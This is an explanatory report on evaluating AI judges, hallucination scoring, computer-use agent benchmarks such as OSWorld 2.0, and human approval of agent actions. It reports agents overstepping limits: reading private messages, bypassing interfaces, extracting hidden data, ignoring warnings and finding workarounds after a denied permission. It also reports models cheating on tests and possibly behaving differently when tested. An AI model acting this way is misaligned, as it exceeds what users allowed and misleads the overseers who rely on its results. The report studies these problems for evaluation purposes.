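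"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether model judges favor longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list at the top, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

It is harder to establish that judges favour their own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to settle the question. A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better, which *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty. Researchers have since used tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Who Judges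 Matters* (2026) reviews this work and reports that judges can also favour models from their own family, even when they score against a rubric. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction.

One simple remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues point out that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Reference solutions made a larger difference in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. This fell to six when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to three when it solved the problem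 in a separate prompt and was then given its own solution as a reference.

Another remedy is to combine several judges from different model families, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes. If three judges each make independent errors 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time. Voting won't correct a bias that all three share, such as a preference for padded answers.

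### Judges of images, sound and video

The same biases appear in judges that handle other modalities. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reversed the order of answers and also replaced some with longer versions that had the same meaning. Reversing the order affected some judges much more than others, and the judges as a group were even more vulnerable to length. They also tended to score their own outputs higher.

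Video remains difficult to judge. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters achieved the best results on six benchmarks, but on a new video benchmark it identified the best of four responses only 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Sound adds the problem of timing, since a clip of a closing door can look and sound right even though the slam comes a second too late. *VA-Judger* (2026) found that two leading multimodal judges had not been trained on comparisons of video with sound, and neither explicitly checked whether the text, picture and sound formed a coherent event.

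One way to handle the many dimensions of quality is to tell the judge which one matters. Each item in the *Omni-Reward* (2025) benchmark contains a prompt, two outputs and a criterion in ordinary words, and the judge must predict which output people prefer by that criterion. The benchmark has nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D models, and a harder version allows ties.

Other results are more encouraging. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) reports strong alignment between its judge and human scores on 280 samples of text, audio, images and video, though an average of 70 samples per modality is too few to reveal much about rare faults. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single judge trained on many tasks together. It was more consistent and closer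 to human preferences than the judges it was compared with, including on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. Since results vary so much between tasks, a company that wants a model to judge its expense claims should first compare the model's verdicts with its clerks' verdicts on real claims.

### Counting invented claims

People can prefer a false answer to a true one, so researchers measure factual error separately. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model generates. The simplest test uses short questions with known answers and sorts the replies into correct, wrong and declined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on one such test, SimpleQA:

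| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Even short answers need a grader that can recognise different wordings. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on 1,000 questions and used another language model to grade them. On 240 random replies from one test condition, the grader matched labels assigned without knowledge of its verdicts 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a program that looked for matching text.

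For longer answers, someone has to check each statement. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography because he could spot the errors himself. He then used models as checkers, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, with recall, the share of false statements that the checker flags. If both were 0.93, the checker would miss 7 of every 100 false statements. It might do worse on a subject whose errors nobody had already compiled.

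Error rates also depend on the topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, a far lower rate than in earlier studies. A model's hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model was asked.

### Whether scoring encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent facts for two reasons. The first comes from learning to predict text. Suppose a test mixes true statements and random errors in equal numbers, and a program uses the model's probabilities to classify each one as valid or not. In the simplest case, they prove:

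error rate of generated text ≥ 2 · (error rate as a classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is, which is usually small at this stage. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that misclassifies 20% of such statements should therefore generate errors about 40% of the time or more. They also derive a bound from facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

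The second reason is that most benchmarks reward guessing, so later training doesn't remove the problem. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the rubric of the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may still rank below a fair answer that contains invented claims.

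They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns more than declining only if:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

At t = 0.75, for example, the penalty for each error is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct loses 0.6 points on average. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −51, even though o4-mini is more accurate. But a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, so evaluations should report the share of questions answered alongside the score.

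*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, without disclosing this to the tested products, so it measures how often they decline to answer in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the rule, because no single model can be best at every threshold without being given the one that applies.

### Replies to the argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the diagnosis and points to four other major benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer. It also explains how the incentive to guess can enter training directly. When developers base rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, any reply without the right number earns nothing.

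Other explanations suggest that new scoring rules won't be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and declining everything else. Such a program would be much less useful than a language model. The SHS paper also notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward falsehoods no matter how benchmarks are scored.

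The proposal also assumes that models can act on a stated threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors until the best policy was to decline most questions, but the models still answered almost all of them. Models can make some use of their own uncertainty, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one model's confidence predicted when it would decline, even without a stated threshold.

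Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points. The models had learned how to decline but barely responded to the threshold, even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

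These were small models. Moon writes that Kalai and colleagues later tried the rule on four frontier models, which declined more often as t rose but still scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that always declines. These tests measure how current models respond to a new instruction, but the main claim is about what models would learn if developers optimised them for different scores. The evidence on that is limited and mixed. Moon trained one model on two thresholds, and it didn't consistently follow other thresholds. But Moon also cites a study in which separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did well when the penalty was high.

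### Faults in the drafted claim

Suppose the drafter's claim for Lyon has four faults. It gives the fare as 81 euros instead of 18, omits the second hotel night, repeats its justification three times and describes a client meeting that never happened. FID doesn't apply to a single text. The table shows how the other methods would probably perform.

| Method | Wrong fare | Missing hotel night | Repetition | Invented meeting |
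|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, with a clerk's version as the reference | Score barely changes | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls, as it would for a true sentence not in the reference |
| Votes by people without the receipts | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Rubric, used by a clerk with the receipts | Caught if amounts are a criterion | Caught if completeness is a criterion | Caught if brevity is a criterion | Missed |
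| Model judge without the receipts | Missed | Missed | May raise the score | Missed |
| Model judge with the receipts | Usually caught | Usually caught | May raise the score | Missed |
| Fact check of each statement | Caught | Missed, because nothing in the text is false | Missed | Caught only if there is a record to check |

A model judge with the receipts might still accept the wrong fare if it misreads the crumpled receipt the same way the drafter did, which is more likely if both use the same model. A clerk can correct that mistake by reading the original receipt. The invented meeting is harder to catch because the receipts wouldn't show whether it happened, so someone has to ask the employee or the client.

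## Testing systems that act

A clerk can judge a drafted claim by reading it. The submitter, however, produces clicks and keystrokes, so someone has to test it by letting it file a claim and then checking what happened in the portal.

### What a test of an agent needs

A classifier can be tested on a list of inputs with recorded answers, but testing an agent requires an environment that changes as the agent acts and that the tester can reset to the same state before every run. For the submitter, this might be a copy of the expense portal with an employee's account, a mailbox and some old claims. Testers often build copies because live websites change their layouts and block automated visitors. An agent with access to the open web may also find the test's answers there.

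The test also needs a limit on steps, time or money, since an agent with unlimited attempts might eventually succeed by trial and error. A harness connects the model to the environment, as in ordinary use, and a grader determines whether the run succeeded.

Some graders check only the final state, such as whether the portal now holds a claim with a taxi fare of 18 euros, and accept any route to it. Others look at the trajectory. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge which ones an agent met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld, a well-known test of the end result. The two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that Opus 5 got undeserved credit on OSWorld. For example, an agent that takes a sensible shortcut can reach the right end state without meeting every listed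 subgoal.

### OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld tasks take people about two minutes each. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), released in June, replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent works on a real desktop with ordinary office, design and scientific software, plus 31 websites that the developers host.

In one task, which is very close to the submitter's, the agent has to file a claim in an old reimbursement portal after reading a guide to its rules. It must match e-mailed receipts with bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new e-mail can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain, so the agent should ask before it submits. A language model with a fixed set of facts plays the user.

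A task has 27 checkpoints on average, all of which concern the final state. Programs check most of them, and language models decide the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score. If sᵢ is the share of the available points that the agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, the two main results are:

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A claim that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints adds 0.96 to the sum for the partial score and nothing to the count for the binary score. Both amounts are the same whether the failed checkpoint was a file name or the fare.

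Before release, two people completed each task, and the developers ran several agents on it. They looked for correct solutions that scored too low and for ways to get credit without doing the task. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route but the scoring program checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

The table gives results for five models with a limit of 500 steps. The last column shows the cost per completed task, which is the cost per task divided by the binary score.

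| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the older OSWorld test. The best system had reached 90.2% by August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). A high score on two-minute tasks was therefore a poor guide to performance on longer ones.

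The partial score makes Opus 4.8 look closer to finishing than it usually was. The 20.6% of tasks it completed contribute 20.6 points to its score of 54.8, so it averaged about 43% on the others. Small differences between models also mean little, because with 108 tasks, a binary score of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two Opus models.

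The step limit affects models differently. *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists a version of Opus 4.7 that could take only one action per step. This version completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at each of the three limits. Because it batches its actions, it averaged only 95 steps per task even with the 500-step limit, so the lower limits had little effect on its score.

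### Why agents failed

Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. Small errors can compound over so many steps, but the recorded trajectories suggest more specific causes.

The agents could usually click and write code well enough, but they more often lost track of information, especially when the instructions didn't state it directly. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and supplier rules while the agents were working, and the agents kept following the old rules. Some agents submitted a visa form without the required financial evidence instead of asking the user for it. In the expense task, an agent read the accounting rules and checked the bank charges, but then submitted a claim with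 errors in details such as the daily allowance and the attachments.

Other failures came from timing. One travel website showed a moving pop-up that a person could easily close. The agent saw the close button in a screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also worked differently. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between these and the screen. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in the chat. These comparisons use one run per model, so they don't show that one style is better.

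Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. XLANG Lab concludes that more checking would help a lot. The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because an agent that rarely detects its errors has little to repair, however much it checks.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness with more checking. A manager chooses one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out with a fresh memory, and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it. The manager plans the next subtask from a record that contains only facts the auditor has confirmed. On OSWorld 2.0, the harness raised the share of tasks that Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. It also let the model switch between the screen and a command line, so the auditing may not account for all of the improvement.

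### Scores since June

Agents have improved quickly on OSWorld 2.0, but many of the newer scores aren't comparable. The August release changed some tasks and grading. Several developers report results only on its "offline" subset of 82 tasks, and some publish only the partial score. The table separates these cases, using results from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the tracking site Steel.dev, and *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

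| System | Task set | Tasks completed | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, better run | Full | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | Full | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Full | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| RSIAgent | Offline | 42.7% | 79.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline | 34.7% | 70.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
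| GPT-6 Astra | Offline | Not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Offline | Not given | 69.2% | Steel.dev |

The best published binary score on the full set has about doubled since June, from 20.6% to 44.3%. The new figure is uncertain because another Opus 5 run on the full set scored only 31.4%, also at maximum reasoning effort, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. Also, 44.33% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108 (47 would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%), so the run may have left some out. Even 31.4% is much higher than any model scored in June.

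Partial and binary scores can also rank systems differently. Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular with a partial score of 73.0%, higher than Muse Spark's, but the agent completed only 28.3% of tasks. Epoch AI charts the binary score and Steel.dev ranks by the partial score, so a reader who sees only one may be misled. The binary score is more useful to an employer who wants finished claims, while the partial score is more useful to developers, who need to see progress on tasks that no agent completes yet.

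RSIAgent, which uses the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, has the highest partial score in the table, but it practised before the scored attempt. It invented exercises related to the test task, attempted the task itself and saved notes on what it had learned. It never saw the official grade. Without the practice, it completed 37.8% of tasks and had a partial score of 72.0%. It is reasonable for an agent to practise in a new workplace, but this makes for an uneven comparison with models that saw each task for the first time.

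### The right result by a forbidden route

Suppose an agent submitting an expense claim can't read the taxi receipt, so it opens the employee's private messages without permission and finds the fare there. The claim is correct, so a grader that checks only the portal would give the agent full marks and miss the unauthorized access. An agent can also follow every rule and still fail because the portal is down.

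OSWorld 2.0 checks separately for harmful side effects on some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed, but included a file with a secret access key. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio after seeing that about 398 megabytes were free. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated robot that had to handle a breakable dish. Seven models broke the dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

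XLANG Lab also examined all 216 trajectories of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about 33% of tasks, the agents bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from an application. When a document-recovery message got in the way, one agent repeatedly shut down the office software and ignored the warnings.

Not all of this is misconduct. An employee who only wants her claim filed may not mind whether the agent fills in a form or sends the same data directly. But the form may contain a warning or a spending limit that the direct route skips. A test of conduct therefore has to specify which routes are allowed.

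It also helps to report task completion and rule violations together for each run, because separate totals don't show how many tasks an agent completed without breaking a rule. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 20. It completed 60 tasks without a violation if all the violations happened in successful runs, but 80 if they all happened in failed runs. Another difficulty is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

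### When the grader is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked how often agents fail a test because of the test itself. They sampled 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from four tests of web browsing and office software. Each trajectory included screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions.

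Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled each of the 150 cases as a genuine failure, an error by the grader, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the cases without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. If the two human groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, the researchers used the majority label across the two models and two groups. For the remaining 46 cases, they accepted the label that both models had given.

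They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was impossible or the environment was broken. Another five verdicts were unclear. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0%.

The errors had ordinary causes. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected its answer. Another had to search the web for a restaurant but got an error page and then a test designed to block bots. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows whose graders check specific database records, the researchers found no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, but that sample is too small to show that the graders are reliable.

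The estimate depends partly on who does the labelling. On the 104 cases that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one human group. These cases were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. The available evidence also affects the estimate. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

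Every trajectory in the sample had a failing grade, so the study can't show how often a grader passes a run that should have failed. A score corrected only for wrong failures may therefore be too high. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. At the rates Dong, Ma and colleagues found, about six of its 60 failures would really be successes and about three would come from broken tasks. Counting the six as passes and dropping the three gives a corrected score of 46 out of 97, or 47%. But if six of the 40 passes were also wrong, the corrected score would be about 41%.

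False passes occur in related systems. In RSIAgent, a model checks the agent's work before submission, and Zhu and colleagues found that it sometimes approved forms with unsupported answers. In some practice runs, the agent treated missing information as a "no", the checker accepted this, and the agent saved it as a rule for later tasks. The official grader caught these errors, so they aren't evidence that OSWorld 2.0 itself passes bad work. But a false pass could do lasting damage if a company used such a checker to train or instruct its agents.

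Dong, Ma and colleagues also looked for the first decisive error in each of the 122 genuine failures. The most common pattern, in 36 of them, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Clicking in the wrong place caused only nine failures. On OSWorld 2.0, agents also had more trouble noticing and correcting errors than operating the screen.

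### One model, several harnesses

A score measures a model and its harness together. For example, in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from every developer alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's software might get.

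Changing the harness can even reverse a ranking. Ma and colleagues list results for WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screen work with programming. The table shows two models' pass rates with each of four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2 | 14.9 |
| OpenClaw | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 35.1 |

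Each model did best with its own developer's harness and worst with the rival's. This could be because developers train their models with the tools and prompts that their own harness uses. Giving both models the same harness would not ensure a fair test, because the result would depend heavily on the choice of harness.

An agent's permissions also matter when comparing test results. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of WeaveBench tasks with the ordinary version of Claude Code, more than Opus 4.7 did. But their runs gave the agent full administrator rights on the computer, while the official runs used a normal account, so they don't treat the official results as a matched comparison.

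The same effect appears with robots. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the company Robocurve, in which OpenAI's Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The model succeeded in all ten attempts, took a median of four minutes, and cost about $13 per attempt instead of $164. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but the savings in time and money are large.

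These results make it hard to say what a model can do, because a low score may mean only that nobody has built a suitable harness yet. Someone choosing a product learns more from testing the complete system with the same tools and permissions it will have in use.

### Time horizons and how to count cheating

Percentages on different benchmarks aren't comparable, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the length of tasks instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half of the time. METR has people and models do many tasks of different lengths, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the models' results. One way to write the curve is:

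P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need to do a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that anyone can rely on it for a two-hour job.

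Ma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the horizon of leading agents has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and 8-fold at the second.

The horizon depends on the kind of task. On OSWorld 2.0, models failed most of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, although METR's estimates for models of the same period run to many hours. XLANG Lab also found that tasks under 30 minutes weren't reliably easy for agents: only 11% had a high average score across five models, while 44% had a low one. These percentages are multiples of one ninth, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks. A scale based on human time also can't account for obstacles such as a moving pop-up, which a person can close in a second but which can stop an agent completely.

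The estimate also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheats by exploiting the test to get credit instead of doing the task. In June 2026, different ways of counting these runs gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so these tasks are beyond its 50% horizon. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the model succeeds in four of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the figure is 70%. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a difference like this can change the 50% horizon a lot.

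None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure shows how often a user would get honest work, but the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't found a way to cheat. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Counting those runs as successes measures only the ability to satisfy the grader. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are best read as signs that the test has too few long tasks.

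### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent that files a claim correctly once may fail the next time with the same receipts, because the model samples its actions and the environment can vary. If each of k runs succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pᵏ, as with the steps of a long task. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, but a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The chance of at least one success is the useful measure for a mathematician who can check every proof and needs only one that works. An employer whose agent files claims every week without anyone reading them needs to know the chance that every run succeeds.

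Agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each task is run eight times, the first agent can be expected to succeed on all eight runs for about 43% of tasks, and the second for 90%. The second is easier to use, because a company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a clerk. The first agent's 43% is the lowest expected result for any agent that averages 90%. This is because, if p is the chance of success on a task and k is the number of runs, the average of pᵏ across tasks is never less than the kth power of the average p.

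Developers have begun to publish results of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. The test asks for figures from real spreadsheets and reports. The model's average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. An average of 90%, reported alone, would not have shown that the model failed at least once on more than a third of the questions.

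Most published scores for computer-use agents still don't show how consistently an agent completes each task. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic reported an average of five runs for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. An average of five runs is steadier than a single run, but it doesn't show whether the agent completed the same tasks each time. The best of three is biased upward. If a benchmark score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above the mean on average.

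Repeated tests are rare partly because they are expensive. At $72.40 per task, running Claude Opus 4.8 once on all 108 tasks costs about $7,800, and eight runs would cost over $62,000. Ruling out rare failures takes even more runs. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each run still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a tester needs roughly 300 perfect runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same price per run, that would cost nearly $22,000 for a single task.

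## Human oversight of systems that act

Human review happens at a different point in each of the three expense systems. With the scorer, a clerk reviews the score before making a decision, and with the drafter, the employee reviews the draft before using it. To get the same protection with the submitter, a person would have to review each action before the agent takes it. She can't review all the actions in advance, because the agent chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one.

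Checking every step of a 300-step task takes a person 50 minutes at ten seconds per step. A typical task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 96 minutes, so the agent saves less than half of that time. At 19 seconds per step, it saves almost nothing. Ten seconds is also optimistic for a step that depends on an e-mail the agent read 100 steps earlier, and the person has to stay at their desk for the whole run.

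### Five roles for the user

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column of the table applies these levels to the expense claim.

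| Level | User's role | What the user does | Filing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The employee fills in the form and asks the agent to read one receipt |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent enters the hotel while the employee writes the justification |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which project the trip belongs to, then carries on |
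| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and supplies things like passwords | The agent does everything but stops before the last click |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can only shut the agent down | The agent files the claim, and the employee can read about it |

The same model could work at any of these levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale rates a system's capacity to act without direction. Feng and colleagues instead describe how much human involvement the designers build in, so they treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

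A high level of autonomy doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision is very autonomous, but it can't do much else. An agent at level 4 may be about as dangerous as one at level 5 if the only safeguard is an approval that is easy to get.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose running it alone on a set of tasks, then gradually adding help from a user until it succeeds often enough. The least help that suffices determines the level. This fits awkwardly with their definition, because the result depends on the agent's capability as well as its design. The method also measures the help an agent needs to succeed, which may be less than the supervision it needs to succeed safely. An agent that always files the claim, but sometimes reads private messages to do it, would pass without help.

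### Approving actions one at a time

Requiring approval before an action works only if the person reads and understands the request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex.

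Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. But they were working on a practice project, and people with their own files at risk might be more careful.

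Smaller studies by other researchers had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company could therefore comply with a rule that a person must approve every action and still have almost no oversight.

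Better wording would help with some of this. The employee can't judge a request to approve "click at (640, 880)", but she could check "submit a claim for 258 euros, of which 18 for a taxi" against her receipts. Programmers have the same difficulty when an agent asks to run a script, because the request shows the script's name but not what it does to their files.

After a user denies permission, agents commonly look for another way to do the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose.

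### Limiting what an agent can reach

Permissions limit what an agent can do without relying on anyone's attention. A harness can confine an agent to one folder, give it read-only access to a mailbox or block payments above 500 euros. The agent can then act within those limits without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, reduced permission requests by 84%. If every step of the 300-step task needed approval, the same reduction would leave 48 requests, or eight minutes of checking at ten seconds each.

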